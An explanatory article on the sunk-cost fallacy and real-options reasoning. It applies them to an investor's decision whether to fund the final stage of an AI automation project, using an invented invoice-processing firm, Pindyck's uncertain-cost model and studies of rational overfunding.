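# Sunk Costs and the Decision to Fund the Final Stage of an AI Automation Project

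## The funding request and what has already been spent

A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered. In standard economics, it should have no weight in deciding what to do next, but people find it hard to ignore, especially when a project has cost a great deal and looks nearly finished. Companies that automate a service sell work that they intend software to do, employ people to do what the software cannot yet do, and lose money while they rely on both. Then they ask their investors for a *final tranche*, the money to finish the automation. The amount already spent can be several times the amount requested, and refusing the request can feel like throwing that earlier money away.

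Money already spent should not count in judging such a request. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to leave out sunk costs and count only the costs and benefits of decisions they have yet to make. AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog*, a post on a venture investor's blog, applies the same rule to a company that has spent $300,000 on a troubled product and thinks another $300,000 would fix it. Only the second $300,000 belongs in the decision, because the first is gone whether or not the company kills the product.

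The *sunk-cost fallacy* is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it, when the future costs and benefits do not justify continuing. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) illustrates it with two friends who hold tickets to a football game on the night of a blizzard. One won his ticket in a contest and decides to stay home. The other paid $12 and wants to go, although the storm is just as bad for him and the $12 is gone either way. Two US senators used the same reasoning in 1981 to defend the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project that had already cost $1.1 billion. They argued that stopping would waste the money already invested. Arkes and Blumer concede that the senators may have had other motives, so the speeches are better evidence of which arguments the senators expected to persuade people than of why they voted as they did.

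*Escalation of commitment* means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Arkes and Blumer cite a 1976 experiment by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw, in which business students who felt responsible for a decision that had lost money then invested more in it than students whose decision had paid off. The sunk cost fallacy is a bad reason to escalate, but an investor who puts in more money after bad news may still be right to do so if the remaining work is cheap and the finished product valuable.

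### Why firms begin with people

The simplest reason is that a firm can earn revenue before its software works. A customer who wants a tax return filed or an insurance claim settled pays for the result and need not care who produced it. theindie-feed.pages.dev's *The AI-Native Services Company* (2026), a guide for founders, recommends charging by the unit (per return, per claim, per loan) and selling to clients who already outsource the work. These clients have a budget for it and only need to switch vendors.

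People also build the market and produce the data that the software will later need. *Pre-Automation*, by the sociologists Vertesi, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), uses its title for the strategy of expanding a workforce while investing in machines to replace it. Its main cases are Uber's drivers and Amazon's delivery workers. The researchers propose that such workers do three things: they accustom customers to the service, take on risks such as buying the vehicles, and trial the work at scale, which generates data for the engineers. They reconstruct the strategy from patents, hiring records and interviews with 41 workers, without access to the companies' internal deliberations, and call their propositions speculative. A firm that processes documents has less risk to push onto its staff than one that needs cars, but it gains customers and data in much the same way.

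Human labor can also be convenient. Shestakofsky's *More Machinery, Less Labor?* describes fieldwork in 2012 and 2013 at a start-up where some 200 contractors in the Philippines performed over ten thousand small tasks a day. The contractors were cheap, the company could add more as demand grew, and their work left its few engineers free to build new products. The drawback is that engineers who are building new products are not automating the old work.

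In an essay from the early days of generative AI, the venture capital firm a16z described how start-ups fall into this trap. A start-up's software handles the common 80% of cases and people handle the rest. Early investors care more about growth than margins, so the company keeps hiring instead of automating. By the time it tries to raise larger sums, it has built an organisation around its human workers that is hard to dismantle. The rare cases are also more expensive to automate. In the essay's example, which uses made-up figures, a cherry-picking robot costs $20 million to bring to 80% accuracy, $200 million to bring to 90% and perhaps $1 billion to bring to 95%. The example shows why a firm that has automated most of its cases may still have most of its spending ahead of it.

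Meanwhile the firm loses money on the work because it charges software prices but has the labor costs of a service. In an earlier essay, from about 2020, a16z put the gross margins of AI companies (the revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product) at 50 to 60%, compared with 60 to 80% or more for ordinary online software and 30 to 50% for services. The figures for AI companies came from interviews with several founders, and the technology has changed a great deal since, so they are more useful for illustrating the problem than as a current benchmark. A firm with a positive gross margin can still lose money overall after paying its engineers and rent.

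A firm's progress in automating can be measured by its *manual share*, the fraction of cases in which a person still does or corrects the work. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study of the workers behind AI systems, distinguishes "AI verification", in which people check what a system produces, from "AI impersonation", in which they act fully or partly in its place. Impersonation always adds to the manual share, while verification adds to it only when the checker changes something, though the firm pays the checker either way. A firm can therefore report a falling manual share without any reduction in its payroll.

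### An invented firm

The figures in this example are for an invented company that reads invoices for other businesses and enters them into their accounts, 10 million a year at $3 each. Software handles 70% of the invoices unaided, and people handle the rest at a cost of $4 per invoice.

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Revenue (10 million invoices at $3) | $30 million |
| People (3 million invoices at $4) | $12 million |
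| Other costs | $20 million |
| Loss | $2 million |

The manual invoices account for the loss. They bring in $9 million but cost $12 million in labour alone. The 7 million automated invoices bring in $21 million, which covers all the other costs and leaves $1 million.

The company has spent $80 million so far and is asking its investors for a final $20 million, with which it expects to cut the manual share from 30% to 2%, or 200,000 invoices a year. The $20 million is the company's estimate of its *cost to complete*, which is all the spending still needed to finish, including the losses on manual work until then. A buyer will pay $5 million for the company today. This is its *abandonment value*, the amount investors would recover by stopping now.

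Many real companies would sell for less. AVC reports that when its writer's firm stops funding a company, the firm almost always writes off the investment.

### What the $80 million left behind

Most of the $80 million is gone, and no decision made today can recover it. The money went to rent, computing bills, and the wages of people who typed in invoices years ago and of engineers whose code the company later threw away.

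Another part survives in things the company could sell. The market for failed start-ups' code and internal records has grown quickly because AI developers want records of real office work to train their systems on. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) describes Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto start-up in 2026 and received about $25,000 for its code, with perhaps $15,000 more to come for its internal files and messages. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports payments of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Google paid $10 million for the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, but that bought 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. The sums that start-ups receive are tiny compared with $80 million of spending.

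The law may reduce them further. The invoice firm's most interesting data is its archive of invoices, which came from its customers. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) points out that a defunct company in Europe cannot sell data it never had a right to. In its 2020 essay, a16z had already observed that customers often own the data an AI company depends on.

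The remaining part is valuable mainly if the company continues the project. The company may be able to use millions of corrected invoices to train the software, if its contracts permit that. Signed customers will bring in revenue that a new entrant would have to win. Staff who know which suppliers send illegible scans can tell the engineers what to fix first. The decision should value these assets by how much they lower the cost to complete the project or raise future income, regardless of what they cost to acquire. An archive that took $10 million of labour to build is worth nothing to the project if a newer model reads invoices just as well without it, and a contract that obliges the firm to process difficult invoices at $3 for years may be a burden.

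Bain Capital Ventures' *Gross Margin is a BS Metric* argues that a young AI company has a good case for treating its labour costs as an asset, much as software companies learned to treat research spending, if it meets two conditions. The human work must create new data that gains value with scale, and the need for that work must fall measurably over time. Both conditions are sensible, and investors can check the second. But an asset entered in the accounts at cost still reflects past spending. A company could meet both conditions and find that its data is worth a tenth of what it paid, so an investor who included the full cost in the funding decision would be counting sunk costs.

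*The Green Book 2026* adds that resources already paid for still have an opportunity cost, meaning the value of their best other use, which may be a sale. For the invoice firm, that value is the $5 million. At least $75 million of the $80 million is therefore sunk, and the investors give up the other $5 million if they carry on. They cannot count the same asset both as a help in finishing the project and as something to sell today.

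### Losses still to come

The people who process invoices next month will also cost more than they bring in, but that loss is not sunk, because the company has not yet spent the money. The investors can still avoid some or all of it by closing the company, selling it or raising the price. Future losses are easy to confuse with past ones because they come from the same staff doing the same work. Someone who has learned to disregard "the money we lost on manual processing" may therefore disregard future losses too.

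Future losses therefore belong in the request, and the invoice firm has included them. It loses $2 million a year, so a two-year build would leave $16 million of the $20 million tranche for engineering, and a four-year build would leave only $12 million. Delay raises the cost to complete even if the engineering costs no more than planned. A firm that requested only the engineering money would understate the project's cost and have to ask for the rest later.

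Accounting can also obscure these losses. The 2020 essay by a16z advised founders to measure their real variable costs and not to record them as research and development. If the invoice firm booked half of its invoice staff as researchers because their corrections train the software, its service would appear to earn $4 million a year before research costs, but the firm would lose as much cash as before.

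A few future payments, such as wages already owed, are unavoidable whatever the investors choose. These affect every option equally, so they are irrelevant to the choice. Payments that arise only if the company stops, such as penalties for breaking a lease or a customer contract, reduce the abandonment value. The $5 million offered for the invoice firm is net of these payments.

### What the investors can do

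The investors in the invoice firm have at least six options, although a founder may present the request as a choice between paying and losing everything. To judge the request fairly, the investors would compare the final tranche with the best alternative.

- Pay the $20 million in full. The company can then hire and plan for the whole job, and the investors lose most of their power to stop it halfway.
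- Pay in stages, with each payment dependent on a result such as a manual share of 15%. *The Green Book 2026* recommends analysing this kind of flexibility, under the name of real options analysis, for projects that are highly uncertain or hard to reverse, though it warns that the probabilities involved can lend the answer a false precision.
- Keep the part-manual service and charge more for it. At $3.20 an invoice the firm would break even, provided no customer left. It would then be an ordinary services business, a kind that theindie-feed.pages.dev says typically tops out at margins of around 30%.
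- Wait. Outside technology may make the remaining work cheaper: Bain Capital Ventures recounts how, within days in December 2023, competition cut the price of using one newly released model from $2 to $0.24 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge). But waiting costs the firm $2 million a year, which someone has to supply, and its competitors can buy the cheaper technology too.
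- Sell the company for $5 million. Buyers for such businesses exist. Fortune (2025) describes venture firms that have committed billions to a strategy of buying call centres and accounting firms for about one year's revenue and automating them. One year's revenue would be $30 million here, but the firms in that plan already earn margins of 10 to 15%, and the invoice firm earns nothing.
- Close it, and sell the code, the equipment and whatever data it has the right to sell. That ends the losses soonest. It would probably raise less than the $5 million on offer, since a buyer of the whole company also gets its customers and its staff.

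## When finishing is worth the money

Investors should pay the final tranche if going on is worth more to them than the best thing they could do instead. Written out, the rule is:

expected value of continuing − cost to complete > value of the best alternative

The expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Every term concerns the future. The arithmetic is simple, but the probabilities and the cost to complete are hard to estimate. Later sections cover how to estimate them.

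### The invoice firm's calculation

If the build succeeds, the firm's annual payroll falls from $12 million to $0.8 million. That turns its annual loss of $2 million into an annual profit of $9.2 million, or $46 million over five years. This total leaves out discounting (valuing later money less than earlier money) and anything the firm earns after the fifth year. If the build fails, we assume the investors can still sell the company for $5 million.

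Let *p* be the chance of success. Paying the whole $20 million at once is worth 46*p* + 5(1 − *p*) − 20, in millions of dollars. Selling today is worth $5 million. Paying is better when 41*p* is greater than 20, or when the chance of success is above about 49%.

Now suppose that the investors can pay $5 million for a first stage that reveals whether the other $15 million will complete the project. If so, they pay the $15 million, and otherwise they sell the company. This plan is worth −5 + 31*p* + 5(1 − *p*). It beats an immediate sale when 26*p* is greater than 5, so the threshold falls to about 19%.

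| Chance of success | Pay $20 million at once | Pay $5 million first | Sell now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$10.9 million | $2.6 million | $5 million |
| 30% | −$2.7 million | $7.8 million | $5 million |
| 50% | $5.5 million | $13.0 million | $5 million |
| 70% | $13.7 million | $18.2 million | $5 million |

Staging helps because the investors keep $15 million whenever the project would have failed. At a 50% chance of success, that saving averages $7.5 million, so they could accept considerable extra expense or delay to have a stopping point. They gain much less if the project is likely to succeed.

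Both thresholds depend on the assumptions. If the buyer withdraws during the build and a failed company is worth nothing, they rise to 54% for paying at once and 32% for paying in stages. A real trial will also sometimes give the wrong answer. If it is right only 80% of the time, whether or not the project is sound, the threshold for paying in stages is about 34%, so at a 30% chance of success the investors would do better to sell.

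These calculations don't include the $80 million already spent. The thresholds would be the same if the firm had spent $8 million or $800 million to reach the same position. The other figures already reflect anything useful that the money bought.

Ignoring past spending can favour finishing a project. Even a successful build would earn only $46 million against total spending of $100 million, so the venture as a whole would lose money. But if success were certain, finishing would bring in $26 million after the remaining cost, compared with $5 million from selling. An investor who refused to finish because the company could never earn back its $100 million would also be making a sunk-cost error, and would end up $21 million worse off.

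Finishing is harder to justify if the part-manual service can support itself. Suppose the firm could save $5 million a year by dismissing the engineers it needs only to extend and maintain the automation. With people still handling 30% of the invoices, it would earn $3 million a year, or $15 million over five years. That is more than the sale would bring, and the investors could still fall back on it if the build failed. The chance of success would then have to exceed about 65% to justify paying all at once, and 31% to justify paying in stages.

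The case for finishing depends on how much it adds over the best alternative, so a higher price has a different effect if the finished business could charge it too. At $3.50 an invoice, the part-manual service would also earn $3 million a year, but the automated one would earn $14.2 million, and the threshold for paying at once would fall to about 36%.

### Earlier rules for when to stop

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out the value of being able to abandon a project at any point. The projects they studied cost money at every stage and pay only at the end. With each stage, the firm moves the project forward and learns more about what the finished product will be worth. They treat the cost of a stage as sunk once the firm has paid it.

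Their rule uses the expected benefit μ, the standard deviation σ of that benefit (a measure of how uncertain it is) and the expected remaining cost C. The firm should continue as long as

C ≤ σ · φ(μ/σ) / [1 − Φ(μ/σ)]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With no uncertainty, the formula reduces to the ordinary rule that the benefit must cover the cost. If the standard deviation is as large as the remaining cost, an expected benefit of only about 30% of that cost is enough. Once it exceeds about 1.25 times the cost, the firm should go on even with an expected benefit of zero. It will probably stop later, but it has a fair chance of learning that the product is worth far more than it thought. This exact formula requires the uncertainty to shrink in proportion to the remaining cost, an assumption that Roberts and Weitzman chose partly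 because it gives a neat answer.

A firm that can choose the order of the work should begin with the stages that give the most information per dollar about whether to finish. Developers of a new aircraft, for instance, test small models in a wind tunnel. A firm that automates its easy invoices first and leaves the illegible ones until last gets savings sooner, but its investors pay for most of the project before they learn whether the hard part is feasible.

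In *Sequential R&D Strategy for Synfuels* (1981), Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied the theory to a proposed US programme to make liquid fuel from coal. In their base case, the government would pay $10 billion in subsidies to learn the true cost. They calculated that the programme was worth continuing as long as the fuel was expected to cost no more than $11 a barrel above imported oil. With an all-or-nothing decision, the government would have rejected any fuel expected to cost more than imported oil.

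Weitzman and colleagues say it is wrong to see the money spent on such a programme as wasted if it stops early, because the possibility of stopping is what made the programme worth starting. They also suspect that three or four stopping points would work almost as well as continuous review, which is encouraging for investors who can meet only every few months.

### Pindyck's model of an uncertain cost

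These rules put most of the uncertainty in the benefit. For the invoice firm the cost is at least as doubtful. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, which the *Journal of Financial Economics* published in 1993, fixes the value of the finished project and lets the cost vary. He distinguishes two reasons why it might:

- *Technical uncertainty* is uncertainty about how hard the work is, which only doing the work resolves.
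- *Input-cost uncertainty* is uncertainty about outside prices and conditions, which change whether or not the firm invests. Pindyck includes government regulations here, since new rules can change the quantity of labour and materials a project needs.

He gives a small example of each. In the technical one, a firm spends $1 on a first phase, which has an even chance of finishing the project. If it doesn't, finishing takes another $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. If the firm committed to finishing, its expected cost would be $3 and its expected loss $0.20. But it can abandon the project instead of spending the $4, which makes starting worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = $0.40, so it should begin.

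In the input-cost example, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today. Next period the cost will either fall to $2 or rise to $4, with equal probability, and then stay there. Investing now earns $0.20. A firm that waits will invest only if the cost falls, and so expects 0.5 × (3.20 − 2) = $0.60. It should wait, even though investing today is profitable. (The example sets the interest rate at zero, so waiting itself costs nothing.)

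The firm in the technical example would learn nothing by waiting, because it can only find out whether the $4 is necessary by carrying out the first phase. The other firm will learn next period's price without spending anything.

The full model extends these examples to a project that takes years. Let K be the expected cost to complete at a given moment and I the rate at which the firm spends. Over a very short time dt, K changes by

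dK = −I dt + β√(IK) dz + γK dw

The term −I dt is planned progress: each dollar spent lowers the expected remaining cost by a dollar. The term with β is technical uncertainty. It contains a random shock, dz, which can raise or lower the remaining cost. Because the term also contains I, it is zero when the firm stops spending. It shrinks as K approaches zero, so an almost finished project has little technical uncertainty left. The term with γ is input-cost uncertainty. It contains another random shock, dw, but not I, so it can raise or lower the remaining cost even when the firm isn't spending.

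Pindyck derives a critical cost, K*, from this equation. The firm should spend as fast as it usefully can while K is below K*, and spend nothing while K is above it. Without uncertainty or interest, K* equals V, the value of the finished project. Interest lowers K* because the firm pays throughout the work and receives V only at the end. For a project worth 10, with spending of at most 2 a year and interest of 5%, the critical cost is 8.93.

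Technical uncertainty raises the critical cost. With an interest rate of zero the formula is K* = (1 + β²/2)V, and a β of 1 means that the standard deviation of the total cost is as large as the expected cost. A project that uncertain is worth starting at an expected cost of up to one and a half times its value. Input-cost uncertainty pulls the other way, and much harder. These are Pindyck's results for the project worth 10:

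| Technical uncertainty | No input-cost uncertainty | Input costs vary by 20% a year | Input costs vary by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 8.93 | 4.95 | 2.26 |
| Standard deviation about 47% of cost (β = 0.6) | 10.69 | 5.90 | 2.68 |
| Standard deviation 100% of cost (β = 1) | 13.77 | 7.57 | 3.42 |

Input costs that vary by 20% a year nearly halve the amount a firm should be willing to spend. Pindyck concludes that uncertainty about input costs matters more than technical uncertainty for most large industrial projects, though he expects the opposite in some research and development.

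The distinction also matters after a firm stops. If the only uncertainty is technical, an idle project doesn't become more attractive, so the firm has no reason to return to it. If input costs are uncertain, a price may fall far enough to justify starting again. Waiting is then different from stopping for good, and a firm can benefit from keeping its code and records in order while it waits.

### Half-built nuclear plants

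Pindyck tested the model on nuclear plants that American electricity companies had already spent enormous sums building. In late 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the companies had to decide whether to finish them. A kilowatt of nuclear capacity was worth about $2,000. In a Tennessee Valley Authority survey, the average expected cost was $1,435 per kilowatt, with about ten years to build.

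Building looks sensible on these figures. Without uncertainty, the critical cost was $1,550. Pindyck used the differences in expected cost between plants to estimate technical uncertainty, and found a standard deviation of 17% to 46%. This uncertainty alone raised the critical cost to between $1,609 and $1,881. But he estimated that the average expected cost also varied by 7% to 20% a year, mostly because of unpredictable changes in regulation. With both kinds of uncertainty, the critical cost fell to between $1,260 and $1,293 at the low end of that range and to less than $900 at the high end, so the average plant was too expensive to start.

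At the high end, halting even plants that were 40% complete would have made financial sense. An average plant at that stage still needed about $860 per kilowatt to finish, roughly the critical cost. Pindyck argues that this seems to justify some of the cancellations of the time, including those of plants 35% and 50% complete. He assumes that a company could stop at no cost and resume later, which makes stopping look better than it was.

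The same figures do not explain every cancellation. One company abandoned its Zimmer plant when it was more than 90% complete. An average plant at that stage needed less than $150 per kilowatt to finish, far below any of the critical costs. Either the remaining work at Zimmer was unusually expensive, or cancelling it was the kind of mistake the forward-looking rule is meant to prevent. The percentage complete is not enough to tell which, because it measures the work already done and the rule depends on the cost of the remaining work.

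### Rare invoices and better models

The invoice firm faces both kinds of uncertainty. The technical uncertainty is how many of its remaining manual invoices are blurred scans that a better image filter would fix, and how many need someone to telephone the supplier. Waiting will not resolve this, but a small trial on a few thousand of the hardest invoices might. The trial must use hard invoices because success on easy ones is weak evidence of success on the rest.

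Outside suppliers' models are closer to an input cost. The firm does not control when the models improve or what they cost, and it benefits from improvements even if it has spent nothing in the meantime. Model prices can change within weeks. OpenAI announced its small model GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and cut the price to $0.20 five weeks later (Woolf, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, 2026). On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the average price per token fell 83% between early January and mid-November 2026 (EconoTimes, *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell*, 2026), though some of that fall may reflect customers switching to cheaper models.

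Not all AI prices are falling. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) estimates that prices halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and 1.55 years for the middle class, but finds no clear trend for the most capable. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reports that token prices and the cost of renting AI chips moved in opposite directions during the year. If one firm buys tokens and another runs its own model on rented chips, one firm's costs could therefore rise while the other's fall.

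The price of doing a fixed task has fallen much faster, because cheap models can now do what only expensive ones could do before. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. It cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

Cheap tokens alone would save the invoice firm little, because its $20 million is mainly for engineers and for losses on manual work. A more capable model could save a lot by reading scans that the engineers would otherwise spend months on. Suppose that finishing is certain to succeed, and that there is an even chance that a model released within a year will cut the cost to complete from $20 million to $8 million, with no change otherwise. Funding now is worth 46 − 20 = $26 million. Waiting a year costs the firm its usual $2 million loss,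 and finishing is then worth either $38 million or $26 million. After subtracting the loss, waiting is worth $30 million on average, $4 million more than funding now.

This assumes that the five profitable years begin a year later. If they end on a fixed date, perhaps because the customers' contracts do, waiting also costs a year's earnings of $9.2 million and is worth only $20.8 million. A year's delay then costs $11.2 million in total, the same as the annual labour saving from finishing. The expected fall in the cost to complete, $6 million in this example, would have to be nearly twice as large to make waiting worthwhile. Rapid progress in AI is a weaker reason to delay for a company that loses money every month than for one that can wait without losing any.

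The investors could combine a trial with waiting by paying now for the work on the hard invoices and putting off the most expensive engineering. The firm could keep those invoices as a test set and, at little cost, run each new outside model on them to see how much of the remaining work it removes.

Pindyck's distinction is less clear, though, when a firm uses outside AI models. The firm pays nothing for the release of a better model, but it may have to test whether that model can read its invoices. *Valuation of Information Technology Investments as Real Options* adapts Pindyck's investment model to computing projects, partly because the cost of some projects can change even when nobody is investing in them.

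### Where the assumptions fail

In Pindyck's basic model, the value of the finished project is known. This assumption is doubtful for an automated service because competitors and customers can use the same cheaper models. If the price of processing an invoice fell from $3 to $2.50, the firm would earn $21 million over five years from the finished project instead of $46 million. Spending $20 million to finish would then be worse than selling for $5 million, even if success were certain. Waiting for better technology may make the project cheaper to finish but also leave it worth little.

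Pindyck shows how to let the value vary as well, though this makes the mathematics much harder. Uncertainty about the value usually strengthens the case for delay. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that with reasonable figures, a firm that can wait without losing the opportunity may do best to wait until an irreversible investment is worth twice its cost.

The models also assume that an unfinished project pays nothing. That is true of a nuclear plant, but invoice software can save money before it is finished. Cutting the manual share from 30% to 15% would save the firm $6 million a year and turn its loss into a profit of $4 million. Partial success makes staged funding more attractive than it looked in the earlier calculations, and it can make stopping halfway a good result.

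Another assumption is that uncertainty is spread evenly over the work, so the last third of the budget is as uncertain as the first. Pindyck notes that technical uncertainty would do more to encourage investment if the early phases resolved most of it. An automation project gets that benefit only if the firm works on its rare cases early. Cost in Pindyck's model also changes in many small steps, whereas a new AI model from outside the firm may remove half the remaining work at once.

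The estimate of the remaining cost must also be unbiased. Weitzman and colleagues state that it should not tend to rise or fall as new information arrives. If founders habitually underestimate this cost, investors have to correct the estimate before using any of these rules. The basic models also leave out an investor's reputation and differences between what founders and investors want, both of which can change what a rational investor does.

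A competitor may also finish first. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, describes the extreme case, in which two identical firms can take an opportunity and the first gets all of it. Each tries to act just before the other, until waiting has no value and both return to the ordinary rule of investing as soon as the expected benefit exceeds the cost. In her own model, the outcome of research is uncertain, so the firm that starts second can still win. Both firms then sometimes wait longer than a single firm would, because each knows that starting will prompt the other to start.

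Meng's *A Patent Race in a Real Options Setting* models two start-ups racing for a patent, using the technical part of Pindyck's cost equation. The loser gets nothing. The racing firms invest more than a cooperating pair would and are worth less. A firm that falls far behind stops spending and resumes only if its rival has setbacks. In *R&D Investments with Competitive Interactions*, Miltersen and Schwartz (2004) also found that competition generally raises total spending and lowers the value of the projects to their owners, but that it shortens development and makes success more likely.

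Comparing an invoice company's situation to a patent race overstates the danger of finishing second, because several firms can sell the same service and customers will not leave as soon as a rival's software improves. Finishing second would still reduce the company's income if the first firm to finish cuts its price or signs the largest customers to long contracts. The investors should therefore compare the benefit of waiting with the income they would lose to a competitor in the meantime, and be wary of a founder who mentions only the competitor.

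A rival can also change the abandonment value. In Kyle and Meng's *Strategic Acquisitions and Investments in a Duopoly Patent Race under Uncertainty*, a large firm may buy a smaller one to prevent a costly race, often when the large firm's research has gone badly and the two are about to compete directly. The $5 million offer for the invoice firm could rise if a bidder's own automation stalled, or disappear if the bidder finished first.

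## When past spending can matter, and why rational investors overfund

People are sometimes right to take past spending into account, because the amount spent may help them estimate something relevant to the decision, such as the cost of the remaining work.

Biologists once suggested that animal parents favour older offspring because they have invested more in them. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that older offspring need less care from then on. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an online essay that reviews this research, describes a test in which some mother mice raised eight pups and others four. A few hours before a male intruder arrived, the experimenters took four pups from some of the mothers of eight. These mothers defended their remaining pups no more fiercely than mothers who had raised only four, while mothers who still had eight fought harder. How hard the mothers fought depended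 on the pups they could still lose, regardless of the effort they had already put into raising them.

### Past spending as evidence

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that reacting to sunk costs can be rational because they carry information, because a reputation is at stake, or because money and time are limited.

When nobody knows a project's total cost, each dollar that fails to finish it can change the estimate of what remains. Whether the estimate rises or falls depends on the *hazard rate*, which here means the chance that the next dollar will finish the project, given that the earlier ones did not. If a tunnel is sure to cost between $50 million and $100 million, a builder who has spent $90 million has at most $10 million to go. The hazard rate rises as the builder spends, and the expected remaining cost falls. But suppose that half of all automation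 projects take $10 million and the other half take $100 million. A firm that has spent $10 million without finishing now knows that it needs $90 million more. McAfee and colleagues, quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, point out that the amount spent is uninformative only if the hazard rate is exactly constant.

They think that greater investment usually means success is closer. That is doubtful for automation, where the cases left until last tend to cost the most. The $80 million the invoice firm has spent could be a reason to expect that much work remains.

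The standard reply is that only the evidence produced by the spending matters. The investors would learn just as much if a competitor had spent the $80 million on the same approach and published the results. If they also have a good direct estimate of the cost to complete, perhaps from a trial on the hardest invoices, the total spent adds little information.

Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, treat past spending as a substitute for memory. In their model, an investor forecasts a project's value, learns the cost of starting it and decides whether to start. Later the investor learns the cost of finishing and decides whether to continue. An investor who remembers the forecast can ignore the starting cost, but one who has forgotten it can infer from a high starting cost that the project looked promising, because they would not have started it otherwise.

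Suppose a project was equally likely to be worth $20 million, $60 million or $100 million. The firm knew the value from a forecast and expected to pay only once. If the project cost $10 million to start, the firm would have gone ahead in all three cases, so the average value of a project it started is $60 million. If it cost $50 million, the firm would have gone ahead only in the two more valuable cases, which average $80 million. A new manager who has lost the forecast and faces an unexpected bill of $70 million should therefore finish the project if it cost $50 million to start and drop it if it cost $10 million.

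A high initial cost can also be a reason to stop, if a project that was expensive to start is likely to be expensive to run. Baliga and Ely use "pro-rata fallacy" for a bias towards stopping and "Concorde effect" for a bias towards continuing, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding.

Baliga and Ely tested their theory in an experiment in which the cost of starting a project was unrelated to the cost of finishing it. Participants who could see all the figures tended to add the first cost to the second, and so gave up too readily. When participants had to rely on memory, the bias reversed, and they were roughly 20 to 30% more likely to finish a project that had been expensive to start. Baliga and Ely consider this partial support, since their theory does not directly explain why people with full information made any error.

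Organisations also lose information, especially when managers leave. Baliga and Ely suggest that Lou Gerstner, who took over IBM in 1993, had reason to continue his predecessor's restructuring because the plan reflected information the company had since lost. The obvious remedy is to write the forecast down. An investor who joins the invoice firm's board can then read the original projections and check which assumptions still hold, instead of guessing from the $80 million how promising the project once looked.

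### Limited money and the cost of coming back

Past spending also limits what an investor can do next. A $100 million fund that has put $80 million into one company cannot start a rival project that needs $50 million. McAfee and colleagues make a similar argument about time: someone with few years left has less time to recoup an investment in something new, and so more reason to stay with a current project. In both cases the decision depends on the money or time that remains, so a fund that had only ever raised $20 million would face the same choice as the first fund.

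Another argument is that staying has option value. O'Brien and Folta (2009) apply it to firms deciding whether to leave a market. By staying, a firm avoids the entry costs it might have to pay again if it left and conditions improved.

Suppose that staying open for another year costs the invoice firm $2 million, and that there is a one-in-four chance of a change in the market that would add $20 million to its value. Staying is worth $3 million on average. If the firm could close and return for $1 million, closing would be better, because it would be worth $4.75 million. If returning cost $30 million, the firm would never come back and closing would be worth nothing. (These figures leave out the money it could get from a sale.)

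The past cost of entry matters here only as an estimate of the cost of returning, and it may be a poor one. Newer AI models could let the firm rebuild its software for much less than it originally cost, but customers who left could be harder to win a second time.

### The wish for a coherent record

The philosopher Ryan Doody gives past spending a more direct role in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*. He argues that people reasonably want to tell a plausible and flattering story about their own decisions. Someone who buys a $100 opera ticket and then stays at home is plainly worse off than if they had never bought it. They either changed their mind or lost a bet about how they would feel. By going, they can hide this from other people and even from themselves.

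The theory also explains why some sunk costs don't influence people's decisions. Nobody who has rented an expensive raincoat feels obliged to wear it in bright sunshine, because wearing it would make the mistake more obvious. People would also feel little pressure to use an opera ticket that a clerk had accidentally given them instead of $100 in change, because although they lost the $100, they never chose to spend it on opera.

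Doody thinks humans came to care about such stories because humans depend on cooperation and prefer partners who are predictable and successful. People now care about the stories for their own sake, much as they enjoy sweet things even without sugar.

One objection is that someone who goes to the opera to protect a reputation is not really honouring a sunk cost. If unused tickets exploded, everyone would go, but only to avoid the explosion. Doody replies that reputation and the sunk cost are much more closely connected in the ordinary case, since having paid for the ticket is what makes staying at home look like a failure. He accepts that a critic can still separate the two motives, but doubts that anyone honours sunk costs for their own sake.

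His most important concession for investors is that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone whose main aim is to make money. A founder spending her own savings may decide that a consistent life story is worth the money, but a fund manager who pays the final tranche for that reason is spending clients' money.

### A manager with a bad decision to hide

A rational manager may overfund a project to protect their reputation. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) model this situation; as Baliga and Ely describe it, the agent loses reputation by reversing an initial investment. The manager chooses a project, learns privately how it is going, and then decides whether to continue. The people who judge the manager's ability see the decision but not the information behind it. Stopping would show them that the first choice was bad, so the manager may continue with a project that is no longer worth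 its cost.

Suppose finishing would lose a fund $5 million, and the partner in charge bears 2% of the loss, or $100,000. If admitting the mistake would cost the partner $300,000 in future pay, the partner does better by continuing, even though the fund does worse. The other partners may know that people in this position hide bad news, and so give little credit for continuing, but stopping can still look worse because it confirms the mistake.

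In this example, the choice to continue depends on who made the first decision and what others will infer from a reversal, not directly on the size of the past investment. A partner who inherited the project would lose nothing by closing it.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* gives a similar account of Concorde. The British government privately regarded the aircraft as a commercial disaster, but at each point politicians and officials found it in their own interest to continue, while the nation bore most of the loss. Legal obligations also made it hard for Britain or France to withdraw.

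### Why founders expect a rescue

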